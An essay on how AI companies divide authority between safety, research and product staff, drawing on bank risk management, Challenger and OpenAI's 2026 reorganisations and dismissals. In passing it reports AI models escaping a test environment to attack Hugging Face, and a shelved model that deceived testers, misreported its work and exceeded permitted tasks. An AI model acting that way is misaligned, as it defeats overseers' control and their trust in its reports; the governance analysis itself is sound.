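In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the 12 frameworks would have scored 52%.

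Companies could close the gap between 35% and 52% by copying each other. Reaching full marks would also require practices that none of the 12 had fully adopted. The most common omissions were numerical limits on acceptable risk, clear thresholds for pausing development, and systematic searches for unknown risks.

These overall scores are only a rough guide to how well a framework divides authority, since governance was one of four groups of criteria. A company could score well by describing its tests in detail while leaving the chief executive free to ignore them. The researchers also scored what companies had written, so the scores don't show whether a committee questions every launch or none. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

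### The missing pair

No developer appears to have published a rule that pairs its safety lead with its commercial head, requires each to consult the other, and lets either take a dispute to a common superior. The nearest example may be Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council. In 2025 its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the senior director of responsibility. Their roles resemble those of Larkfield's two executives, but a chief operating officer is not quite a commercial head, and Google DeepMind has not published a procedure for disagreements between them.

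Such rules may exist inside these companies, since a developer has little reason to publish how its executives handle disagreements. Safety and product staff probably also settle many disputes in ordinary meetings with the chief executive. But employees and outsiders cannot hold a company to a procedure they have never seen.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer shares the decision with the chief executive, who at Larkfield would settle the dispute. This gives the officer more standing than a safety lead who shares a decision with the head of sales. But when the two disagree, no executive is left to hear both sides, and only the board is above them. Anthropic already has a procedure for sending difficult Risk Reports to the board and the trust when marginal risk is important to the case. It could use the same procedure whenever the chief executive and the officer cannot agree.

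## Whether safety should be separate from research and product

In 2025, the Responsible Scaling Officer who judged Anthropic's models was also the company's chief science officer. A bank would normally treat that combination as a conflict of interest. OpenAI deliberately moved towards it in July 2026 by putting its safety teams under an executive who is also responsible for research.

A separate safety team, which assesses a model's risks, has a different manager, budget and career path from the people who build and sell the model, while an integrated team shares a manager with them below the chief executive.

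### The argument from advocacy

The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole made a theoretical case for separation in *Advocates* (1999). They asked why courts and political systems rely on partisans to gather evidence when one neutral investigator could look at both sides. Their answer assumes that finding evidence takes effort, that people search harder for a cause that rewards them, and that an impartial judge hears both sides.

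A simple version of their model fits Larkfield. The company plans to launch with its usual safeguards. Evidence of danger would justify a delay, and evidence that the model is unusually safe would justify a wider release. The original plan stands if neither kind of evidence turns up, or if both do, because they cancel out. Each search takes effort K and succeeds with probability x. Larkfield can't see how hard anyone searched, so it can base rewards only on the final decision.

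Suppose Larkfield hires one neutral investigator and pays a bonus, w, whenever the findings change the plan. Searching on one side changes the plan with probability x. Searching on both sides changes it with probability 2x(1 − x), because two successes cancel out. The second search adds only x(1 − 2x) to the chance of a bonus, so the investigator will do it only if wx(1 − 2x) is at least K, the value of the effort it takes. If x is 0.3, the bonus has to be about 8.3K. The investigator earns it 42% of the time, so Larkfield pays 3.5K on average for two searches that take 2K of effort. If x is 0.5 or more, no bonus is large enough.

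If the safety lead gains only from a delay and the commercial head only from a wider release, each wins with probability x(1 − x), or 21%, by finding evidence when the other finds none. A reward of about 4.8K is enough to make each search. Larkfield pays each K on average, or 2K in total, and the scheme still works when x is above 0.5.

An investigator who has found grounds for a delay gains nothing by also finding grounds against it, but an opponent does. No sensible company would pay cash for delays, but the reward could be a promotion, a reputation for good judgement or the satisfaction of having prevented harm. An executive in charge of both safety and research is like the single investigator, but success in research also gives that executive a reason to want the model released.

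### How well the premises fit an AI developer

The first premise holds easily, given the size of the trial that Larkfield would need and the revenue that every week of testing delays.

Berg's mortgage study supports the second premise, because the risk managers who reduced defaults differed from the loan officers mainly in how the bank paid and judged them. The premise may matter less for safety staff who would look for dangers whatever their employer rewarded. But even they need time and computing power, and their manager decides how much they get.

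Rewarding people for advancing a cause also gives them a reason to hide evidence against it, a problem Dewatripont and Tirole considered. Larkfield's safety lead might run a second trial, get a reassuring result and not report it. The commercial head could expose this only if they knew the trial had taken place. A developer that separates the two roles should therefore log every test before it starts and give both sides the raw results.

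The third premise is the weakest, because the judge is usually a chief executive who has promised investors a launch. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive ignores good evidence of danger half the time. The safety lead's chance of winning falls from 21% to 10.5%, and the reward needed to justify the search doubles to about 9.5K. If the reward stays at 4.8K, the safety lead stops searching. As long as the safety lead keeps searching, the commercial head's chance of winning rises to 25.5%, because evidence of danger that the chief executive ignores no longer cancels the commercial head's evidence. A biased judge can therefore cause a shortage of evidence as well as misread the evidence that is found.

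The failure of the third premise seems to show only that separation is much less useful without a better judge, not that Larkfield should merge the two roles. If it did, the same chief executive would still decide, but would hear from one executive instead of two. A separate safety lead at least produces evidence that someone less biased, such as a board committee or a regulator, can examine later.

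### The case for integration

Dewatripont and Tirole's investigators gather facts about a project that already exists, but much of a safety team's work is changing the project. Whether a model misleads its users or ignores their instructions depends heavily on how its developer trained it. A reviewer who first sees the model two weeks before launch can ask for a delay or an extra filter but can hardly ask for different training. If Larkfield's safety staff had helped choose the training data, they might have removed the most dangerous biology papers and avoided the dispute.

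An integrated safety team could let fewer unsafe models through than a separate reviewer, even if it is noticeably worse at detecting them, because it can prevent some dangers during training. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models would be unsafe if safety staff had no part in designing them. A separate reviewer who misses one in five unsafe models would let four through. If an integrated team prevents half of the dangers during training, 10 unsafe models remain, and the team does better than the reviewer as long as it misses fewer than four of them.

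Integration also helps safety staff stay well informed. NASA's safety staff lost arguments over Columbia partly because the programme's managers had more information. AI methods change within months, so a tester who leaves research to join a separate department may soon be out of date. A manager in charge of both engineers and safety staff can also order the engineers to hand over an early version of a model, which a separate department might have to request.

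Another advantage of putting both teams under one manager is that they can settle a disagreement in an afternoon, without waiting for the chief executive. If a developer releases a model every two months, a six-week review between rival departments will finish when the next model is nearly ready.

Finally, separate departments can become rivals. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates withhold what they know from a superior who might overrule them, and engineers may do the same with an outside reviewer. Someone who works beside the engineers every day is more likely to hear about a strange result.

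The drawback of having safety and research share a manager is that disagreements settled quickly leave little record. If the manager sides with research, the chief executive and the board may never learn that anyone objected. Integration also helps most with safety work that involves building, and much less with deciding whether a finished model is safe enough, where the manager's own success may depend on the answer.

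### OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced the change in a memo that Wired obtained. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, took over his role in the interim, reporting to Glaese.

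Chen gave two reasons. In the memo, he wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them after much shorter cycles, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. In a statement to Wired, he said that safety needed an "earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions."

The second reason is a good argument for integration, and the best one. The first supports both sides. Faster releases make coordination harder, but they also increase the pressure to approve a model before anyone has finished testing it, which separation is supposed to counter.

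Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 and became head of safety systems in 2024. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, describes Heidecke's work as covering model alignment, reward systems used in training, and tests for dangerous abilities. One person was therefore already responsible for both making models safer and measuring how dangerous they were before the reorganisation, which kept these responsibilities together and moved them under research. Stan also notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. Heidecke left soon after the change, but Chen's public statement thanked him without giving a reason for his departure.

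Some critics cared more about the new reporting line than about who had left. In *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, the newsletter aidatumpoint objected that the safety teams now reported to Glaese, who reported to Chen. This seems a little unfair to Glaese, who previously ran alignment. The objection is stronger when applied to the length of the line, since a serious worry has to get past two research executives on its way up. If each passed on 80% of such worries, only 64% would get through.

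OpenAI did not merge safety with product. PYMNTS cites a CNBC report, published the same day as Wired's, that Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder, was taking over the ChatGPT business and had become its new second-in-command. Brockman, the closest OpenAI had to a commercial head, was therefore much more senior than the interim head of safety. In a dispute with him over a launch, Chen could argue for safety with more authority than Heidecke or Jain could have. But Chen could also drop the safety case in exchange for something research wanted, such as more computing power.

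On the commercial side, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also reported that Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left in August after less than a year and that Dali Rajic replaced her. It cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation. Such frequent changes are a problem under either structure, because staff with a concern have to work out who is now responsible for it.

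### Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI described the change as part of a "streamlining process" before it sold shares to the public, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic in February. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reported that he would stay and focus on AI that improves itself.

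OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) includes the same statement. Constantin added the denial to the article on 18 August and conceded that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

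Both sides agreed that OpenAI had divided the work by subject, so they were arguing partly about the word "team". Three specialists with the same manager could be called one team or three. It matters more who combines their findings. Constantin's original complaint was that no single team now had an overall view. OpenAI's answer implies that Jain had one, but Jain also had to run the rest of the safety organisation.

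The incident before the change shows why somebody has to combine the specialists' findings. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. A cyber specialist would study how the models got in, and a specialist in self-improving AI might study why they acted without permission. Neither would necessarily ask whether the next model could do both more effectively. Dividing the work by subject brings each specialist closer to the relevant engineers, but it makes risks that span several subjects easier to miss.

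### Delaying a model under the merged structure

OpenAI soon showed that its new structure could delay a model. On 28 September 2026 it announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes inaccurately described what it had done, and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks. Jain publicly explained the decision, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". TechRadar said in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that it expected OpenAI to release a modified version fairly soon.

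This is decent evidence that a safety team inside research can sometimes delay a launch. It is weaker evidence that it can do so against the wishes of research and product. A model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work is also a bad product, so executives had commercial reasons to hold it back. A better test would be whether the team could delay a model that customers loved but that also helped a few people make weapons.

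The delay was also easier to justify in September than it would have been a year earlier. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes it as part of a broader industry push to slow development until safety measures caught up, and Rai notes that Sam Altman had joined that call earlier in the month. Because the chief executive publicly favoured caution, the safety team may not have needed much independence.

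David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 launches, resigned and argued that AI needs safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes his complaint that AI developers work with "far less redundancy and rigor". The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. Redundancy requires checks that don't all fail together, which favours separating safety from research and product. But Robinson blamed the company's culture more than its structure, and he may well have thought that moving the safety teams again would change little.

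A dispute in October showed how much the reporting line controls. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken rules on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote that the head of safety had called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces its defence, which the company presented as a note from its "research leaders". Whichever account is right, research executives publicly defended the dismissal of safety staff. The three researchers addressed their protest to bodies outside that reporting line, including the board and its Safety and Security Committee.

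### The EU's division of responsibility

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets a written standard on this question in its safety and security chapter, which is for developers of the most advanced models. In Commitment 8, signatories promise to define "clear responsibilities for managing the systemic risks stemming from their models" at every level of the organisation, provide adequate resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model.

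The code names four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that regulators will presume to be good enough.

| Responsibility | Work involved | Who holds it in that arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run activities such as research or product |
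| Support and monitoring | Assisting and checking the risk owners, and conducting risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run research or product |
| Assurance | Telling the overseers whether the process is adequate | For example, the head of internal audit |

This is close to the three lines model with the board added on top. The strictest part is the code's rule that the monitoring executive "must not also be responsible for" core business activities that may create systemic risk, such as research and product development. Smaller companies get a looser rule.

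The rule is only a condition for the presumption, so a signatory could in principle divide the work differently and argue that its arrangement suits its structure. The rule also restricts what the monitoring executive runs but does not require that person's superior to be independent of research. On this reading, Glaese could not be OpenAI's monitoring executive while running both research and safety. Jain's responsibilities might qualify, but the code requires a member of executive management, and an officer two levels below the chief research officer may not be one. OpenAI could also have given the role to somebody else.

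Anthropic would face the same difficulty if its monitoring executive were a chief science officer responsible for research. Microsoft's published arrangement fits more easily because the executives who make its final decisions are responsible for AI governance. These comparisons rely on job titles and public frameworks, and a company may have assigned the four responsibilities differently in documents it gives regulators.

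Outsiders will struggle to check the safety arrangements of companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only under limited conditions. Regulators see more, because signatories must give the EU's AI Office a complete, unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

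Developers must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. CSET explains that regulators will assume that a developer following the code is complying with the Act, which spares the developer paperwork and legal uncertainty. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not specify which executive must do so, so a company that has not signed the code can propose its own division of responsibility.

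The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission could begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls. OpenAI's reorganisation came a few weeks before the Commission could start asking who monitored the company's risks. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

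### Evidence from banks

Banks have argued about the independence of risk officers for longer than AI developers have, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested that independence severely. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of the strength of risk management at more than 70 large listed American bank holding companies. The index covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive and among the five best paid, how their pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

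Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by the average fall in a bank's shares on its worst 5% of trading days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next. Using the previous year's score makes it less likely that the losses caused the change in risk management. It doesn't rule out that careful directors both hired strong risk officers and avoided bad loans for other reasons.

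In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that American banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had higher share returns and returns on equity during the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly made no significant difference or were associated with worse results.

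This study is the closest available evidence on dual reporting for a safety lead, and it supports a line to the board. But banks chose their own reporting lines, so those that gave risk officers access to the board may have been better managed in other ways. The study also covers a single crisis and measures what happened to shareholders. A bank that makes bad loans eventually loses its own money, but much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people with no connection to its developer.

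Later research is less encouraging. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, found that large American banks expanded their use of new and risky derivatives after appointing chief risk officers. They suggested that the new officers wanted to raise shareholder returns while satisfying regulators, and that trading managers policed themselves less once someone else was responsible for risk. That loss of vigilance resembles the social shirking that Sagan feared at nuclear sites. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, found that setting up a risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average, though they thought such committees could be valuable for other reasons.

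These results conflict less than they seem to, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing a risk officer had, while Pernell and colleagues measured what followed the appointment of one. A risk officer may restrain a bank if they have high pay, a place among the top executives and an active committee to report to. With only a title, they may just reassure everyone else. If the same is true of AI developers, appointing a safety lead without power could do more harm than appointing nobody. The pay comparison is a useful test because it is hard to fake. Larkfield's directors could ask where the safety lead's pay ranks among the company's executives and whether the commercial head earns three times as much.

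### Dividing safety work and auditing it

A developer can integrate the people who make models safer into research and product teams and keep a separate group to judge whether the models are safe enough, which is the arrangement that works best for each. Larkfield could place 30 of its 40 safety staff in research, where they would help to choose training data and build safeguards. The other 10 would work for the safety lead, run their own tests and estimate the residual risk. In the earlier example, prevention during training left 10 unsafe models in every 100. A separate reviewer who missed one in five of those would let two through, compared with four under separation alone.

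The arrangement would duplicate some tests and leave 10 good testers with less time for prevention. The testers would need access to each model from early in its training, or they would again be reading results the night before launch. Larkfield might rotate people between the two groups to keep the testers' knowledge current. But Stuckenbruck's engineers paid most attention to the manager they expected to return to, and a tester on a one-year loan from research might do the same. Permanent posts with their own path to promotion would be safer, even if the testers' knowledge became outdated a little faster.

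The board would still need a way to find out whether the division worked in practice. Schuett's proposed internal audit function is meant to help with this. The auditors would be independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. They would look for weak risk management practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and offer staff another place to report concerns. At Larkfield, they could check whether the 10 testers had received the access they were promised, whether anyone had rerun a test with easier settings, and whether the dispute log was complete.

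Auditors would not decide on launches, and they would usually arrive too late to settle an argument two weeks before one. They would help with the next launch, because everyone would know that someone might compare the signed estimate of residual risk with the raw results.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practices. Having the board committee appoint the auditors and set their pay would reduce the risk of capture. The last limitation may be the hardest to overcome at an AI developer, because many of the people who know enough to audit a frontier model's tests already work in the teams the auditors would examine.

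## How these arrangements fail

### Launching without the review

A required review has no effect if someone launches without it. Executives are more likely to decide that the rule doesn't apply than to ignore it openly, perhaps because they regard a test as too small to count as a release or believe the company's lawyers have made an exception.

Both arguments may have influenced the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, its largest investor. In a response to a British government request for AI safety policies, Microsoft wrote that the two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release, and Microsoft named GPT-4 among the models that had been through this process.

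In 2022, however, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without telling them and without the board's clearance. A New Yorker investigation, summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. If so, OpenAI's own failure came afterwards, when Sam Altman briefed its directors for many hours without mentioning the test, according to a passage from the investigation quoted in *OpenAI #16*. One director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it from an employee as she was leaving the meeting. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the test among the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman in 2023.

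According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one.

The dispute over a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, came up in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one (Piedmont Exedra). Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had told the truth, she said no (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor to his own AI company (Bloomberg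 Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Murati's sworn testimony deserves more weight than a lawyer's contention, but it doesn't establish what the company's lawyers had told Altman.

An exemption should therefore count only if the person who grants it sends it in writing directly to the safety lead. If Larkfield's commercial head said the lawyers had exempted the new model, the safety lead could ask to see their note. Larkfield could also set up its servers to block a model's release to customers until the approval is in the system. The test in India needed a different remedy, because Microsoft's staff did not answer to anyone at OpenAI. A contract could have forbidden Microsoft to use an early copy on the public without clearance, and the joint board could have reported breaches directly to the directors of both companies.

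### Asking an engineer to think like a manager

A company can follow every step of a review and still defeat its purpose by changing the question the reviewer answers. The best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger. On 27 January 1986, the evening before its launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). They feared that the rubber seals in the rockets' joints would fail in the cold, and forecasters expected the overnight temperature to fall well below freezing.

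NASA's managers objected strongly, and Thiokol asked for a break in the call. During the break Jerald Mason, a senior executive, told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then recommended the launch over their engineers' objections. A seal failed the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

As head of engineering, Lund had been judging whether the seals were safe. Once he was acting as one manager among several, he was judging whether Thiokol should support its customer's launch, and nobody with authority was left to decide whether the seals were safe. Mason did not need to overrule or replace him. The engineers also testified that NASA had reversed the usual burden of proof, and staff later said the same about Starliner.

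NASA's Lawrence Mulloy argued that the evidence did not clearly link the damage to cold, because seals had also leaked on a warm day. But that comparison left out the flights without damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found damaged seals on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above, but on every colder launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that the managers had gradually come to accept seal damage as normal and believed they were following the rules, rather than knowingly gambling with lives. If she is right, they might have approved the launch even without Mason's remark.

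Requiring separate signatures for the risk estimate and the launch decision would help keep the two judgements apart. If a reviewer changes a recommendation shortly before a launch, the common superior should receive both versions and an explanation of the new evidence that justified the change. Thiokol's managers had no new evidence when they changed their recommendation after the break. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval never learned that the engineers had objected, and two conflicting recommendations would have been hard for them to miss.

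### Leaving risk officers out

A sidelined risk officer keeps the title but learns of decisions too late to influence them, or watches colleagues change the limits meant to restrain them. At Larkfield, the equivalent would be raising the framework's limit from 10 points to 15 after seeing the trial's results.

HBOS, a large British bank, nearly collapsed in 2008 and had to be rescued. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that its central risk staff had low status compared with the divisions that made the loans. Successive heads of risk had little experience of risk work and knew that their best chances of promotion were elsewhere in the bank. Paul Moore, who ran regulatory risk at HBOS until 2004, told Parliament in 2009 that he had lost his job after warning that the bank was growing too fast. He said his replacement had come from sales.

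HBOS denied that it had dismissed Moore for his warnings, and an investigation by the accountants KPMG supported the bank. KPMG was also the bank's auditor, so the same conclusion from another firm would have been more convincing. Still, keeping Moore might not have saved the bank, because his work mainly concerned how it sold its products to the public, and its largest losses came from lending to companies.

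Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that failed in September 2008, had a well-regarded chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, and written risk limits. As the bank expanded into property and takeover loans, its managers exceeded some of the limits and then raised them. They moved Antoncic to another job in 2007. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, reported in 2010 that managers had repeatedly overridden the bank's risk controls. He also concluded that the law allowed these business judgements, because the limits were the bank's own and it could change them.

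A reporting line to the board would have helped at either bank only if the directors had used it. A more reliable protection is to require a board committee's consent before a limit is changed, and to apply the new limit only to models that nobody has tested yet. The committee could also count the important decisions the safety lead took part in each year.

### Promising resources and not delivering them

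A safety team that can't run its experiments will have little to report, even if its manager never overrules it. In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years.

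Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker that it actually received 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of this was on OpenAI's oldest machines, with its worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. *OpenAI #16* quotes the magazine's account that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

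The promise was weaker than it sounded. If a company has 100 units of computing power when it promises a team 20% over four years, one reading is that the team gets 5 units a year, which would be 2.5% of the total after the company doubles its capacity. The reported figure is still below what this narrow reading requires, but by much less than a comparison with 20% suggests.

Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had taken second place to products. Altman agreed that the company had much more to do. Sutskever also resigned that month, and OpenAI moved the team's work to other parts of the company, as Sun Journal reports.

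Companies can also limit the time safety teams have to do their work. Fortune (2024) cites sources who said that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. An OpenAI representative said that the company's preparedness team had the full support of top executives, according to Sun Journal. A team can have that support and still have too little time for testing.

A promise of resources should therefore specify a share of current computing power, on the same hardware the product teams use, and a board committee should review each quarter how much the safety team received. A six-week test could take 60 weeks if it gets only a tenth of the promised machines. Larkfield could automatically delay the launch whenever the testers received less than their allocation, which would give the commercial head a reason to make sure they got it.

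### When each assumes the other has checked

Suppose Larkfield agrees to launch with biology questions blocked. The safety lead's staff confirm that the filter works in the test version, and the commercial head's engineers copy the model to the public servers. Each side assumes the other has checked the filter there, so both executives sign in good faith, and the model launches without its filter.

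Someone who knows that nobody else is checking might check before 90% of launches, leaving 10% unchecked. Two people who rely on each other might each check before only 60%. If their lapses are independent, 16% of launches go unchecked (0.4 × 0.4). Two people do better than one here only if each checks before more than about 68% of launches.

Changes to OpenAI's safety teams could cause this kind of confusion. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that by April 2025 two successive heads of the Preparedness team had moved to other work, and OpenAI had divided the team's work among several other teams. OpenAI said it had brought governance together under the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders would serve one-year terms to combine continuity with fresh views. That could make responsibility clearer, and no public evidence shows that anyone missed a check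 because of the changes.

The usual remedy is a list of checks with one named person responsible for each. At Larkfield, the list would include the filter on the public servers as well as the filter in the test version, and an empty box would stop the launch. This takes little effort, but it works only if someone thinks of the right checks.

### When the safety lead shares the commercial view

A captured safety lead still attends every meeting and signs every form, but has come to judge risks as the commercial head does. This can happen without dishonesty. A safety lead who spends each day with product managers hears in detail how delays hurt them, but never meets the people a dangerous model might harm. Career hopes can have the same effect, as the parliamentary commission thought they did at HBOS.

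When one person is responsible for both safety and products, that person has to settle the conflicts between them. Before she left OpenAI in 2024, Murati supervised its engineering, research, product and safety teams and was also its main contact with Microsoft, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*. Leike therefore complained about computing power to someone who was also responsible for the products competing for it.

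Her reported answer might show that product needs came first, or only that she knew how little computing power was available. She was one of the executives who complained about Altman's management in 2023, and she later gave evidence about the safety board, so holding both jobs had not made her indifferent to the rules.

A reporting line to the board doesn't help much against capture, because a safety lead who agrees with the commercial head has no disagreement to report. Directors could instead compare the safety lead's risk estimates with those of an outside evaluator who tested the same models. If the two were equally cautious, the safety lead would have the lower estimate for at least nine of ten models only about 1% of the time. Such a result would give the directors a reason to investigate, though it would not show whose estimates were right. It would also help if the safety lead's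 next job did not depend on the commercial head.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* traces the company's investigation to a September article about Astra, a new model whose design reportedly improves performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff asked to see their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

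In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI alleges breaches of its rules on sensitive information and refers to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. It adds that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* notes that the company also spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no details in public.

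The researchers deny leaking anything. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. In posts that The Indian Express quotes, he wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and gave him nothing in writing. Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He later said that part of him hoped the cause was only a badly run investigation.

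Outsiders can't tell who is right. Both someone leaking secrets and a careful person discussing legitimate work might use disappearing messages, and OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish evidence about individual employees. A board committee could help by examining the evidence in confidence before the company dismissed anyone whose job was to find risks. Requiring the committee's consent every time the company wanted to dismiss a junior researcher would be cumbersome, but a quick review would be feasible.

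The dismissals may discourage other staff even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues don't know exactly what the three did wrong. A researcher who can't tell which conversations with METR are safe will probably have fewer of them. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the company would have said so in any case. He argues that staff will believe the company only if they see that colleagues who speak up don't suffer for it.

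An earlier dismissal concerned staff access to the board. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner disputed this, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said that HR had officially warned him for sending the directors a memo about weak security, as *OpenAI #8* recounts. If his account is accurate, OpenAI's staff could reach the board but could not rely on doing so safely.

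### What embedded evaluators can add

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, with access to its staff and systems, but are employed by another organisation. The developer's executives don't set their pay or decide their promotions, which removes one of the main pressures on a safety lead. The evaluators can also watch how the company behaves between launches, whereas an outside tester with a few days' access sees only a nearly finished model.

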